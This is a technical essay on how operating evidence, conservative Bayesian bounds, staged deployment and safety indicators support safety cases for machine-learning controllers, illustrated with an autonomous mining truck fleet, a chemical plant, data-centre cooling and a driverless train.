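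The remedy is to test the rare classes more than their expected share requires. If no class's share can rise by more than ten percentage points, 300 extra tests of class 3 limit the growth of the bound to a factor of about 2.3. Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the total by half, keeps the original bound for any change within that limit. The extra testing seems a worthwhile precaution for a company that does not yet know where its customers will use a system.

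A class that is missing from the record has to count as if the system failed every time. Suppose the new site has a tunnel that trucks pass through on one cycle in 1,000, and the original trucks never drove in a tunnel. The bound rises to more than 2,000 dangerous failures per million hours. This is far too high as an estimate, but the record alone does not justify a lower figure. About 2,400 clean passes through the tunnel, with people present as often as usual, would bring the bound back to 2.5.

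For conventional software, the same formula can use parts of the program instead of kinds of demand, with n_i as the number of times each part has run. The bound grows if a new site relies on a part that rarely ran before. This version does not work for a neural network because essentially the same code runs for every image, so the counts would be equally high for scenes the network handles well and scenes it has never processed.

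### Where these calculations break down

All of these methods are least reliable when a change adds a new kind of failure. The original record provides no information about mistakes that only the retrained detector makes. The no-worse calculation accounts for such mistakes only through the 5 per cent of doubt and the 150,000 new cycles. The 5 per cent describes a different kind of change if it comes from past releases that only adjusted a few settings and this release replaced the whole network.

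The new cycles may not help either. The retrained detector's 75,000 hours cover only about three months. If these were dry months, the detector has never worked in heavy rain, and its record could not include failures that happen only in those conditions. The confidence formula ignores this gap because it treats the cycles as a random sample of the whole year's work, but Bishop and Povyakalo's rule accounts for it. If a tenth of future cycles will be in heavy rain and the retrained detector has met none, the bound from its own record is more than one dangerous failure in ten cycles. The original detector's rainy hours could lower that figure only if the safety case also claimed that the retrained detector is no worse in rain. That claim would need separate evidence, such as a comparison of both detectors on stored images of people in the rain.

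Repeated updates weaken the claim. If the mine retrains the system ten times, and each retraining independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing no harm, the chance that all ten were harmless is only about 60 per cent. A good update may make up for a bad one, but the engineers can't assume it will. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe combining evidence across several changes as an open problem.

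Software that may have no faults is an easier case. Salako and Muhammad note that later work adds a prior belief that the software may be fault-free, which lets earlier operation support stronger claims when there is little data after the change. A learned detector can't benefit from this because it is certain to miss someone eventually.

The no-worse formulas also assume that the old system never failed. Salako and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a failure in a critical system usually leads to a repair and a fresh assessment, and they leave the case where the old system did fail to future work. That case is common, however, because a near miss is one of the most likely reasons to retrain a detector. If the mine had retrained its detector because a truck failed to stop for a surveyor, the engineers could not use these formulas. They would also have to ask whether the beliefs behind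 the 80 per cent had been wrong from the start.

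## Placing operating evidence in the safety case of a learned controller

The mine can claim with about 88 per cent confidence that its retrained trucks meet their target, provided that the engineers can defend their beliefs about the retraining. That figure applies to the trucks as complete systems, but a safety case also includes claims about the detector, the stopping system and the people on the haul roads. The same logs support some of these claims far better than others.

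### Four uses of one record

Counting dangerous failures directly supports a claim about the whole truck's failure rate. Its main advantage over analysis is that it covers every cause of failure, even those nobody has thought of. But this evidence accumulates slowly, and a count of zero does not show which part of the truck was responsible for the absence of failures.

Engineers can also use the record to check their assumptions about the environment. If they assumed that people enter a truck's path twice per thousand hours, data from the location tags can confirm or refute that. About 2,400 encounters in 1.2 million hours are enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 per cent. Evidence about the environment is the part of the old record that remains most applicable after the controller is retrained.

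If the log contains the detector's outputs, and someone has worked out the correct outputs, it is also evidence about the detector as a component. But component results of this kind are rates per image, while a truck takes many pictures of the same person and has to find that person once, early enough to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that finds traffic lights in 87 per cent of the test images that contain them. If errors in successive images were independent, a detector that missed 13 per cent of images would miss the same object 20 times running about twice in 10¹⁸ attempts. In another of their examples, a tracking program lost 19 per cent of pedestrians over 20 consecutive images. The two programs do different jobs, but the contrast suggests how wrong the independence assumption can be, since whatever hides a person in one image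 usually hides them in the next.

The fourth use of operating records is to find counterexamples, since a single event can be enough to disprove a claim in the safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe one from a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. In clinical use, the system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A simple count of misclassifications would have recorded such a case as a success. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and the developers had to go back to their original hazard analysis.

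### What the stopping system hides

The trucks' clean record is weak evidence about the detector, because the stopping system has been braking whenever the detector missed someone. Suppose that it catches 99 per cent of those misses. The table shows how likely the original detector's record of about 2,400 encounters would be to stay clean with detectors of very different quality:

| People the detector misses | Misses in 2,400 encounters | Expected dangerous failures | Chance of a clean record |
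|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.024 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 24 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 120 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 240 | 2.4 | 9% |

A detector that missed one person in 20 would be alarming on its own, but a fleet using it would still have a 30% chance of finishing four years without a dangerous failure. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only miss rates above about one person in eight. To learn more, the engineers have to count every miss, including those that the stopping system made harmless.

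The record is also weak evidence about the stopping system, which has to act only when the detector fails and so is tested less often when the detector is good. If the detector missed 24 people and the stopping system braked for all of them, it has passed 24 tests, which support a claim that it fails on at most about 12 per cent of misses. If the detector had missed only one person in 1,000, the stopping system would have passed two or three tests, and the engineers would know almost nothing about its reliability.

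Splitting the record between the two parts does not create new evidence. If the detector misses one person in 100 and the stopping system fails on at most 12 per cent of misses, the truck fails at most about once in 850 encounters, which is close to the one in 800 already given by the direct count for the whole truck. The split is worthwhile because engineers can then test each part separately, and much faster than encounters with people accumulate in operation.

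### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose that tests show that the detector misses one person in 100 and that the stopping system, tested on its own, also misses one in 100. Multiplying these would give one dangerous failure in 10,000 encounters, but thick dust can make both miss the same person. The next table shows how much difference this can make:

| Encounters | Share | Detector misses | Stopping system misses | Both miss |
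|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Thick dust | 10% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0.67% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.068% |

The truck fails about once in 1,500 encounters, nearly seven times as often as multiplication suggests. The two parts don't even influence each other here. In clear air and in dust alike, one part's miss makes the other's no more likely. In general,

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(stopping system misses) + covariance

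The covariance measures how much the two parts tend to fail in the same encounters. It would be smaller if the stopping system used radar, which dust affects less than it does cameras, and it could be negative if each part were more reliable in the encounters where the other was less reliable. But the engineers have to show this with other evidence, because the separate averages don't measure how the failures are related. For this reason, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) calls it an open challenge to derive each part's required reliability from a target for the pair.

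The engineers can always validly multiply the detector's miss rate by the chance that the stopping system fails on an encounter the detector has missed. In the example, that chance is 6.8 per cent, not 1 per cent. Measuring it requires testing the stopping system on the people the detector misses, so an ordinary acceptance test with dummies in good light is not enough.

A sample claim from Bloomfield and colleagues shows how easily this requirement gets lost. Two cameras each feed a different detection algorithm, each algorithm finds 85 per cent of vehicles, and the chance that both miss a vehicle is 2 per cent (15 per cent squared, rounded down). They attach an analysis showing that the failures are independent, and add in a footnote that the figure depends on weather and time of day and that developers should use the worst case if possible. The 2 per cent would have no support without the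 analysis and the footnote.

They also object that a monitor and the part it watches can be linked more directly, for example by relying on the same positioning signal. They suggest giving the monitor a different kind of input and its own computer, or admitting some dependence and allowing for it in the calculation. The monitor in their example uses no machine learning, because engineers need more confidence in it than in the part it watches and can verify conventional code more thoroughly.

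A monitor that uses the network's confidence score is a doubtful case. Developers can train a network to output this score along with its answer, and a low score can indicate unfamiliar surroundings. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the score is not a probability, so someone has to find a safe threshold by testing, and again after any change to the model. Retraining would therefore invalidate the monitor's record as well as the detector's. Another method makes small changes to an image and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. This works with any network but does not reliably recognise unfamiliar scenes, because a network may give the same wrong answer to every variation of a scene it has never learned.

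### The mine's argument written out

In their safety argument, the engineers allow half of the target, 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, for cases where both the detector and the stopping system miss a person. The other half must cover all other dangerous failures, such as brake faults and collisions with occupied vehicles.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet as it now runs has at most one dangerous failure per million hours | 1.2 million clean hours with the original detector, 75,000 with the retrained one, and the engineers' stated beliefs | The confidence is 88%, not 95%, and relies on a no-worse claim that the raised reporting threshold undermines |
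| People come into a truck's path no more than twice per thousand hours | Location tags from about 2,400 encounters | Visitors and contractors may not wear tags |
| The retrained detector misses at most 1 person in 100 | About 150 encounters, stored images and staged tests | Even 150 encounters without a miss would support only 1 in 50 |
| The stopping system fails on at most 1 in 40 of the people that the retrained detector misses | Logged interventions and staged tests in dust | Nearly all the logged interventions followed mistakes by the original detector |
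| The truck stops within the calculated distance once the brakes are applied | 1.2 million hours with the same brakes and code | Hard stops on wet ramps are rare in the log |
| Needless braking by the stopping system does not cause collisions | Log of needless stops and of the gaps between trucks | A truck behind may be following too closely for a stop that nobody expected |
| The log contains every dangerous failure | Staged encounters, repair orders and first-aid records | These sources miss a near miss that left no trace and that nobody saw |

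Multiplying the figures for encounters, the detector and the stopping system gives 0.002 × 1/100 × 1/40, or 0.5 failures per million hours. This is valid because the claim about the stopping system covers only people the detector misses. If it covered people in general, the same calculation would provide much weaker support for that failure rate.

Engineers who are 95 per cent sure of each of the three claims can, in the worst case, be only 85 per cent sure of all three together. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, they need to be about 98.3 per cent sure of each. For the stopping system, that requires 162 detector misses in which the system stops successfully every time. At one miss per 100 encounters and two encounters per thousand hours, the fleet would need 8.1 million hours, or 27 years, to record that many misses. The evidence for the stopping system therefore has to come mostly from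 staged tests and from replaying encounters that the detector is known to get wrong.

The mine should also keep the whole-truck claim from the first row in the safety case, since it does not depend on this breakdown. The breakdown can leave out a hazard that nobody listed, but the count of failures on real roads includes any failures it caused. Both routes draw on the same log, so an error in the log would weaken both, and the engineers shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

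*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, usefully sorts such objections into doubts about the context (are the conditions as described?), the evidence (is it accurate and relevant?) and the inference (does the conclusion follow?). The visitors without tags raise a doubt about context, the unseen near misses about evidence, and the old detector's interventions about inference. A statistical confidence figure covers only chance variation and whatever doubts the engineers have built into their prior beliefs. Another year of clean hours would raise the 88 per cent but provide no more information about the mine's visitors.

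### What the methods and standards ask for

Four documents now shape safety cases for learned components, and none of them tells the mine how many clean hours it needs.

AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues set out, has six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, write its safety requirements, then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, using a template for the argument at each stage. Operating evidence enters at the last stage, deployment. Developers list their assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive, and they have to show that someone will manage any violation of these assumptions throughout the system's life. This includes monitoring the model's performance in operation and periodically reviewing whether the safety requirements are still right.

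AMLAS test results can't replace an error rate measured in operation. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult cases, such as fog combined with partly hidden signs in low light, so the share of errors in those tests will usually differ from the share in use. They also explain that the smaller computers in vehicles often need a version of the model with less precise weights, and that developers have to repeat the verification on the final hardware. An operating record has an advantage here because it comes from the version people use.

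AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, but Festor and colleagues have applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes, so there are no labelled right answers to check it against. Festor's team found it hard even to define unsafe treatment, and needed clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work it out together.

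UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, makes a safety case its central requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of the trend towards setting high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Under the standard, developers should tie measurable indicators to their claims and revise the case when experience in the field contradicts it. Operating evidence therefore continually tests the argument, but developers still have to choose and defend the numbers.

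ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, summarise its four phases as choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements for an AI system, so a developer who follows all four phases must still decide what failure rate is acceptable.

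The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and challenging arguments. It requires a side claim wherever the argument moves from evidence to a conclusion. For the mine, the engineers must state that hours with the original detector are evidence about the retrained one, and either defend that claim or record it as an assumption. They must also answer each defeater or leave it visible. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that turning these doubts into a single confidence figure is still a research topic.

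| Method or standard | Main role of operating evidence | What the developer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | To check deployment assumptions and reveal new hazards | How much operation supports a failure rate, and the safety case for the rest of the system |
| UL 4600 | To test claims continuously after release | Which indicators and limits to use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | To add to the evidence from the four phases | What level of safety the AI system must reach |
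| Assurance 2.0 | To support a stated claim through a stated and challenged inference | How to combine the remaining doubts |

For an operator with a long record, Assurance 2.0 seems the most useful of the four, because the weak point is nearly always the inference drawn from the record. AMLAS is better for identifying evidence that the record lacks, but it can produce very long arguments. Zeller and Schnitzer cite the AMLAS safety case that Borg and colleagues built for a pedestrian-detection system. The argument was huge even under very restricted conditions of use, and it was not clear whether it was complete.

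### Combining the operating profile with robustness tests

It is hard to say what should support the prior confidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues propose basing it on evidence from development. They split the network's error rate into three parts. The first is unavoidable because people would label the same image differently. The second arises if even the best network of the chosen design could not do the task perfectly, and the third if training did not find that network. Evidence about the data, the design and the training bears on different parts. Operating data then raise confidence only in the total error rate, and only while the network stays unchanged.

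Several of the same researchers later turned this into a calculation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input. Their model uses the operating profile and also tests of robustness, meaning how well the network's answer holds up when the input changes slightly. It has four steps:

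1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. Images with different true labels differ by at least some minimum amount, so a small enough cell has only one right answer.
2. Estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Test many slightly altered inputs in each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, and add up the results.

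In symbols, if Op_i is the probability of cell i and λ_i its error rate,

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

This gives the mine a better use for the old record than counting clean hours. Suppose that of the original detector's 2,400 encounters, 85 per cent were with people in plain view, 12 per cent with people in dust and 3 per cent with people crouching or partly hidden. If the retrained detector misses 0.2, 2 and 10 per cent of these respectively in tests, its overall miss rate is 0.17 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.71 per cent, which is within the claimed 1 in 100. People crouching or partly hidden account for the largest part of that rate. If their share of encounters doubled at the expense of people in plain view, the overall rate would rise to 1.0 per cent, the claimed limit. The calculation takes only the shares from the old record, and retraining did not change them.

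Dong and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square, each with one of two labels. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated an error rate of 0.49 per cent. A plain average over the cells was lower, at 0.30 per cent, because the network's mistakes lay near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

The error rate on ordinary test points, however, was 1.8 per cent. If those points came from the same distribution as the inputs in use, this is a direct estimate of the same quantity, and it is nearly four times as high. Dong and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the network is robust, but it could also result from a fault in the method. Most cells contain no data and so have no label. The model then treats the network's own majority answer in the cell as correct, so it records no errors for a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout.

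The paper's upper bound also needs care. It is given as 0.4899 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence, barely above the estimate. This agrees with the paper's formula only if the number listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

For real images there are far too many cells to test, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test the surroundings of a random sample of images. One case study was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects structures such as pipes and has to recognise six kinds of object. They traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to a structure, so that they could turn a limit on collision risk into a limit on the network's error rate. They thought the performance of human divers would be a sensible target, but that data on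 it might be lacking.

The other study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes images altered on purpose to fool the network. Adversarial training made the network more robust, but its average precision on the signs (a combined score for finding and naming them) fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. A developer who tested only robustness would have chosen this network, even though the researchers concluded that a loss of this size can make a network less reliable overall.

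The model depends on seven stated assumptions, two of which are especially hard for the mine to accept. The data have to represent real use, but developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of image. Inputs within a cell also have to vary evenly, but small pixel changes poorly represent the variation on a haul road, where a worker turns sideways or the sun moves behind a shovel. Dong and colleagues discuss both problems and suggest reweighting the data and modelling natural variation. The method also covers only classification, not whether the detector locates the person correctly, reports in time and keeps track of them, all of which the truck needs to stop. The mine could use the result as part of its prior confidence in the detector, but not as the dangerous failure rate of a truck.

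### Reinforcement learning in a chemical plant

The longest published run of a learned controller in heavy industry is a good case for judging how much such a record can prove. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, and the chemical manufacturer JSR let a reinforcement-learning program run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The test lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional control methods could not handle this part of the plant. Yokogawa (2022) concluded from the test that such AI "can be safely applied in an actual plant".

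The program then controlled a column at the plant for almost a year, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, officially adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa's later article *"A world's first" is now routine* describes autonomous control there as routine.

This is an impressive engineering result, but the announcements are about how well the program controlled the column, which is different from a count of dangerous failures. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that there were none. The formula 3.0/T then gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

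| Clean operation | Upper bound on dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 per thousand hours |
| A full year, 8,760 hours | 3.4 per ten thousand hours |
| 34 years | 1 per hundred thousand hours |

A controller that averaged three dangerous failures a year would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. The bound for the full year is also 34 times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict safety level for continuous operation in IEC 61508. The claim "safely applied" is therefore much stronger than 840 hours of operation, or even a year, can support alone.

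The safety of a plant run by a learned controller has to depend on its interlocks, which are separate devices that shut off a feed or a heater when a pressure or level passes a limit. IEC 61511 already takes this approach with ordinary control systems. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, the plant's operator cannot claim that the system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, however smoothly it has run.

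Suppose the learned controller pushes the column past a limit three times a year, the highest rate consistent with a clean year. If an interlock fails on one in a thousand of those occasions, the plant has a dangerous event about once in 330 years. Nearly all of this figure comes from the tests and analysis of the interlock, and very little from the year of operation. The calculation also holds only if the interlock's failure rate applies to the situations that this controller creates. For example, if the controller and the interlock take the liquid level from the same faulty sensor, the controller may overfill the column and the interlock will not trip.

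An assessor of a similar plant should therefore ask how often the interlocks tripped, how often staff took over, and which sensors the controller and the interlocks share. A year with no trips would be stronger evidence than a year with no accidents, because interlocks that never tripped cannot have hidden the controller's errors.

### Cooling data centres

Google's data centres use a similar division of work for cooling, a less dangerous task. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a system that controls the cooling equipment directly. An earlier version had only advised the operators. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best settings within its safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions. The local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before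 carrying them out, and operators can switch the AI off at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

Those savings are evidence that the AI controls cooling efficiently. The local control system would have rejected settings outside its limits, so an assessor would need to see the rejected instructions, not just the savings, to judge how often the AI would choose a harmful setting if nothing checked its instructions. Overheated servers are also a much smaller hazard than an overfilled distillation column, so even a perfect record in data centres would be weak support for using the same design in a chemical plant.

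### A driverless regional train without a service record

In the German research project safe.trAIn, Siemens and its partners wrote an example safety case for a driverless regional train that would use machine learning to detect obstacles on the track. They had no operating record to use. The case covered only certain functions, and it was a study of method, not an approval to carry passengers.

Zeller and Schnitzer, both at Siemens, describe how the project started from a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as wrong labels, poor robustness and data that do not represent real use. The engineers turned each problem into checkable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible, and then looked for evidence that the system met them. They found suitable methods for most of the problems. Experts still had to set many of the thresholds by judgement, because it is often unclear how much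 a weakness in a network affects the safety of a train.

For four of the problems, the project could not show that it had dealt with them:

| Problem | Why it remained open | How operating data could help |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images may differ from real ones | No published method shows convincingly that the difference is harmless | Compare the network's errors on real and synthetic images of the same kind of scene |
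| Unreliable behaviour in rare situations | Engineers need to identify these situations first, and to detect unfamiliar ones in service | Supply rare situations that nobody thought of |
| Uncertainty in the network's answers | The project did not address it | Check whether low confidence really goes with more errors |
| Conditions that drift away from the training data | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train | Show how far conditions have moved since training |

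All four are about the gap between the engineers' data and the railway the train would run on, which is where operating evidence is most valuable. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a way to collect some of this evidence before driverless service begins, by running the detector on a train in normal operation without giving it control. While a driver is in charge, engineers can log every miss by the detector, and no monitor turns it into a clean result. However, the driver may slow down earlier than the automated train would, which could give the detector an easier view of each obstacle.

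They dismiss one further problem, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change over the years, on the grounds that a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The human body will not change in that time, but the things people bring onto a level crossing can. A regional train can stay in service for 30 years, and a detector trained before electric scooters became common would have had few pictures of people riding them.

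## Staging deployment and updating the case in service

The mine's engineers are about 88 per cent confident that the retrained trucks meet the target, and they need to be 95 per cent confident. More operation would help, but it also puts people at risk. The engineers can start with a more modest claim, that the fleet will run for the next few months without a dangerous failure. If it does, they will have more evidence for the months after that.

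### From a failure rate to a period without failures

Trucks that meet the target failure rate can still have a dangerous failure in any given year. If their rate is exactly the target of one dangerous failure per million hours, a fleet that runs 300,000 hours a year has a 26 per cent chance of at least one in a year.

Confidence in a failure rate is an even poorer guide to how a system will perform in the coming year. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider someone who is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. That leaves a 1 per cent chance that the bound is wrong, in which case the system might fail on every demand. They prefer requirements that state the probability of no failures over a given amount of future operation.

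A claim that a system will run for its whole lifetime without a dangerous failure is much easier to support if there is some chance that it has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure from its failure rate that it will meet them all without a dangerous failure, engineers would have to show that it fails dangerously on at most one demand in 100,000. A 90 per cent probability that the software has no dangerous faults gives the same assurance, because software without such faults never fails dangerously.

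### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use this idea to decide how far a fleet can safely expand. Their confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that engineers can claim, with the required confidence, will be free of accidents.

Let P be the engineers' prior probability that the trucks have no dangerous faults. A sceptic may assign the other 1 − P to any failure rates, and Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst choice is a single rate, r. After T clean hours, the probability of another F clean hours is then

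(P + (1 − P)e^(−r(T + F))) / (P + (1 − P)e^(−rT))

The sceptic has to choose r with care. Trucks with a very high rate would almost certainly have failed already, and trucks with a very low one are unlikely to fail soon. If P is 0.92 and F is five times T, the worst rate is about 0.37/T. Faulty trucks would then have had a 69 per cent chance of completing the first T hours without a failure, and have an 84 per cent chance of failing in the next 5T. The probability of a dangerous failure in that future period is

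(0.08 × 0.69 × 0.84) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 0.048

With 92% prior confidence, a failure-free record therefore supports 95% confidence in about five times as much future failure-free operation. The multiple does not depend on the record's length, because the sceptic's worst-case failure rate falls as the record grows.

The retrained trucks have run for 75,000 hours, so they would get a horizon of 375,000 hours, or 15 months for the fifty trucks. The multiples that Bishop and colleagues calculate for other priors give very different horizons:

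| Prior confidence in no dangerous faults | Future operation as a multiple of the past | Horizon after 75,000 clean hours | Time for fifty trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 15,000 hours | 18 days |
| 82% | 1 | 75,000 hours | 3 months |
| 90% | 3 | 225,000 hours | 9 months |
| 92% | 5 | 375,000 hours | 15 months |
| 95% | 100 | 7.5 million hours | 25 years |

Before the first truck moved, the engineers in the last row already believed almost everything they now claim. An assessor at the other extreme has no favourable beliefs and considers all failure rates equally likely. By Littlewood and Wright's formula, that assessor could make a claim only for a period a nineteenth as long as the past operation, or less than five days for the trucks.

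An assessor can also get a long horizon by describing the doubt carelessly. Suppose the engineers spread their 8 per cent doubt evenly over all failure probabilities per cycle, from zero to one. After only ten clean cycles, or five hours, they would be more than 99 per cent confident that the trucks will never fail. The even spread looks pessimistic because faulty trucks would fail on half of their cycles on average, but it makes most of the imagined faulty trucks so bad that five clean hours rule them out.

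### A growing fleet

The horizon is an amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose the trucks' manufacturer starts from zero and delivers new trucks at a steady rate. The number in service after time t is proportional to t, so the total operation is proportional to t². If the past supports five times as much future operation, the total at the end of the horizon is six times the total so far. With h as the horizon in calendar time,

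(t + h)² = 6t², so h = (√6 − 1)t ≈ 1.45t

When a fleet grows through deliveries at a constant rate, a clean first year supports about 17 more months of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. This holds whatever the delivery rate is.

Sudden growth has a larger effect. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot in which five vehicles run for two years. With no new vehicles, their record would support ten more years of operation. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, this horizon falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. The horizon recovers as the larger fleet builds its own clean record, so a company that wants to expand quickly mainly needs to do so in stages.

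Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that airliner certification already works this way in effect. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, while test flights before certification might number a thousand. A thousand flights are far too few to support a claim about 62 million, but with 92 per cent prior confidence they support 5,000 more, roughly what six aircraft would fly in six months at five flights a day. If those flights are free of failures, the next stage is 30,000 flights. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, not as the regulators' own reasoning, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

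### Why a learned detector gets a shorter horizon

The 15 months depend on the belief that the truck's stopping system has a high probability of no dangerous faults, which the mine cannot defend. Bishop and colleagues think a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a controlled setting, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle found by lidar, could plausibly have such a probability. The mine's stopping system also has to find people in thick dust, where it and the detector sometimes miss the same person. Engineers can believe at most that such a truck has a low failure rate.

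Suppose the engineers are 92 per cent sure that the rate is at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Over 375,000 hours, trucks with that rate would have 0.0375 dangerous failures on average. The remaining 8 per cent of doubt alone uses nearly all of the 0.05 allowance for a claim at 95% confidence. Together, they bring the probability of a dangerous failure to about 8 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, the engineers have to shorten the horizon to about 168,000 hours, which is less than seven months.

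The engineers were 80 per cent confident in that rate, not 92 per cent, which reduces the horizon to about 55,000 hours, or just over two months.

The fleet's horizon also can never exceed about 20 months, however long its clean record. This is because the sceptic always assumes that good trucks fail once per ten million hours, and at that rate the chance of a dangerous failure reaches 5 per cent after 513,000 hours. To get past that limit, Bishop and colleagues suggest using other evidence for a lower rate, such as much more simulated driving or proofs of particular safety properties.

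Renewing the claim is also riskier for a learned detector. If the trucks have a 92 per cent chance of containing no dangerous faults, the chance that they ever fail dangerously is at most 8 per cent, however often the mine extends their operation. But a detector with even a small failure rate will eventually fail. A series of two-month claims, each sound at 95 per cent confidence, therefore does not support a claim about the life of the fleet.

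### Running new software in parallel

When the mine next retrains the detector, it can first run the new version on all fifty trucks while the existing detector stays in control. The engineers then compare both detectors' outputs with the workers' location tags.

This produces evidence about the detector much faster than a small release does. The fleet has about 50 encounters with people a month. The engineers need about 300 encounters without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that the new detector misses at most one person in 100. Collecting that many takes the fleet six months and would take five trucks five years.

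The second network needs its own computing capacity, or it might delay the one in control. Parallel running can raise the engineers' prior confidence, but it does not show how the truck behaves with the new detector in control, so its hours do not count as operating hours for the new configuration.

### Releasing to a few trucks first

The next step is to put the new detector in control of a few trucks. The horizon calculation cannot justify the first shift, because it multiplies the number of clean hours already recorded, and that number is still zero. Until there is a record, people near the trucks need some other protection, such as an attendant in the cab with a brake. Hours with an attendant still count toward the record, as long as reviewers judge each intervention by what the truck would have done without the attendant.

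Suppose the engineers are again 80 per cent sure of one dangerous failure per ten million hours or better. Clean operation then supports about 0.8 times as much future operation, as long as the totals are small. A release plan could look like this:

| Stage | Trucks with the new detector | Hours in the stage | Approximate time | Total clean hours at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant in the cab | 5 | 5,000 | 2 months | 5,000 |
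| No attendant | 5 | 4,000 | 7 weeks | 9,000 |
| First expansion | 10 | 7,200 | 6 weeks | 16,200 |
| Second expansion | 20 | 13,000 | 6 weeks | 29,200 |
| Whole fleet | 50 | 23,300 | 4 weeks | 52,500 |

The whole fleet has the new detector after a little more than six months. Bishop and colleagues give a faster example for a test fleet on public roads, requiring 90% confidence and using a multiple of three. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Together they complete 13 vehicle-months, which supports 39 more, or about four months for the nine cars.

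A few vehicles cannot sample every condition the fleet will meet. If the mine's first five trucks all work on level roads in the dry season, their operating hours provide very little evidence about wet ramps. The mine should rotate the trucks through all its routes and shifts, and extend any stage that has missed a season.

### Indicators and stop thresholds

To detect errors in the safety case before a dangerous failure occurs, engineers can choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. Reports by RAND have popularised a distinction between lagging indicators, such as accidents, and leading indicators, such as near misses, which come earlier and more often. Bishop and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish how leading indicators relate to accidents.

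The mine's written argument already provides that link, because it includes figures for the detector and the stopping system. Each figure implies a number of events that the fleet should not often exceed in a month:

| Indicator | Claim | Expected monthly if the claim is only just true | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People the detector misses | At most 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 3 | Return to the previous detector |
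| People who come into a truck's path | At most 2 per thousand hours | 50 | 70 | Recalculate the failure rate and look for the cause |
| People that both the detector and the stopping system miss | At most 1 in 4,000 | 0.0125 | 1 | Stop the fleet |
| Staged encounters missing from the log | None | 0 | 1 | Stop counting hours until staff find the cause |

If the detector misses exactly one person in 100, there is a 1.4 per cent chance of three or more misses in a month, which would trigger a false alarm about once in six years. If it misses one in 20, the chance is 46 per cent, and the alarm would come after about two months on average, by which time the detector would have missed about five people. If the stopping system fails on one in 40 of those people, there is a 12 per cent chance that a truck fails dangerously before the alarm.

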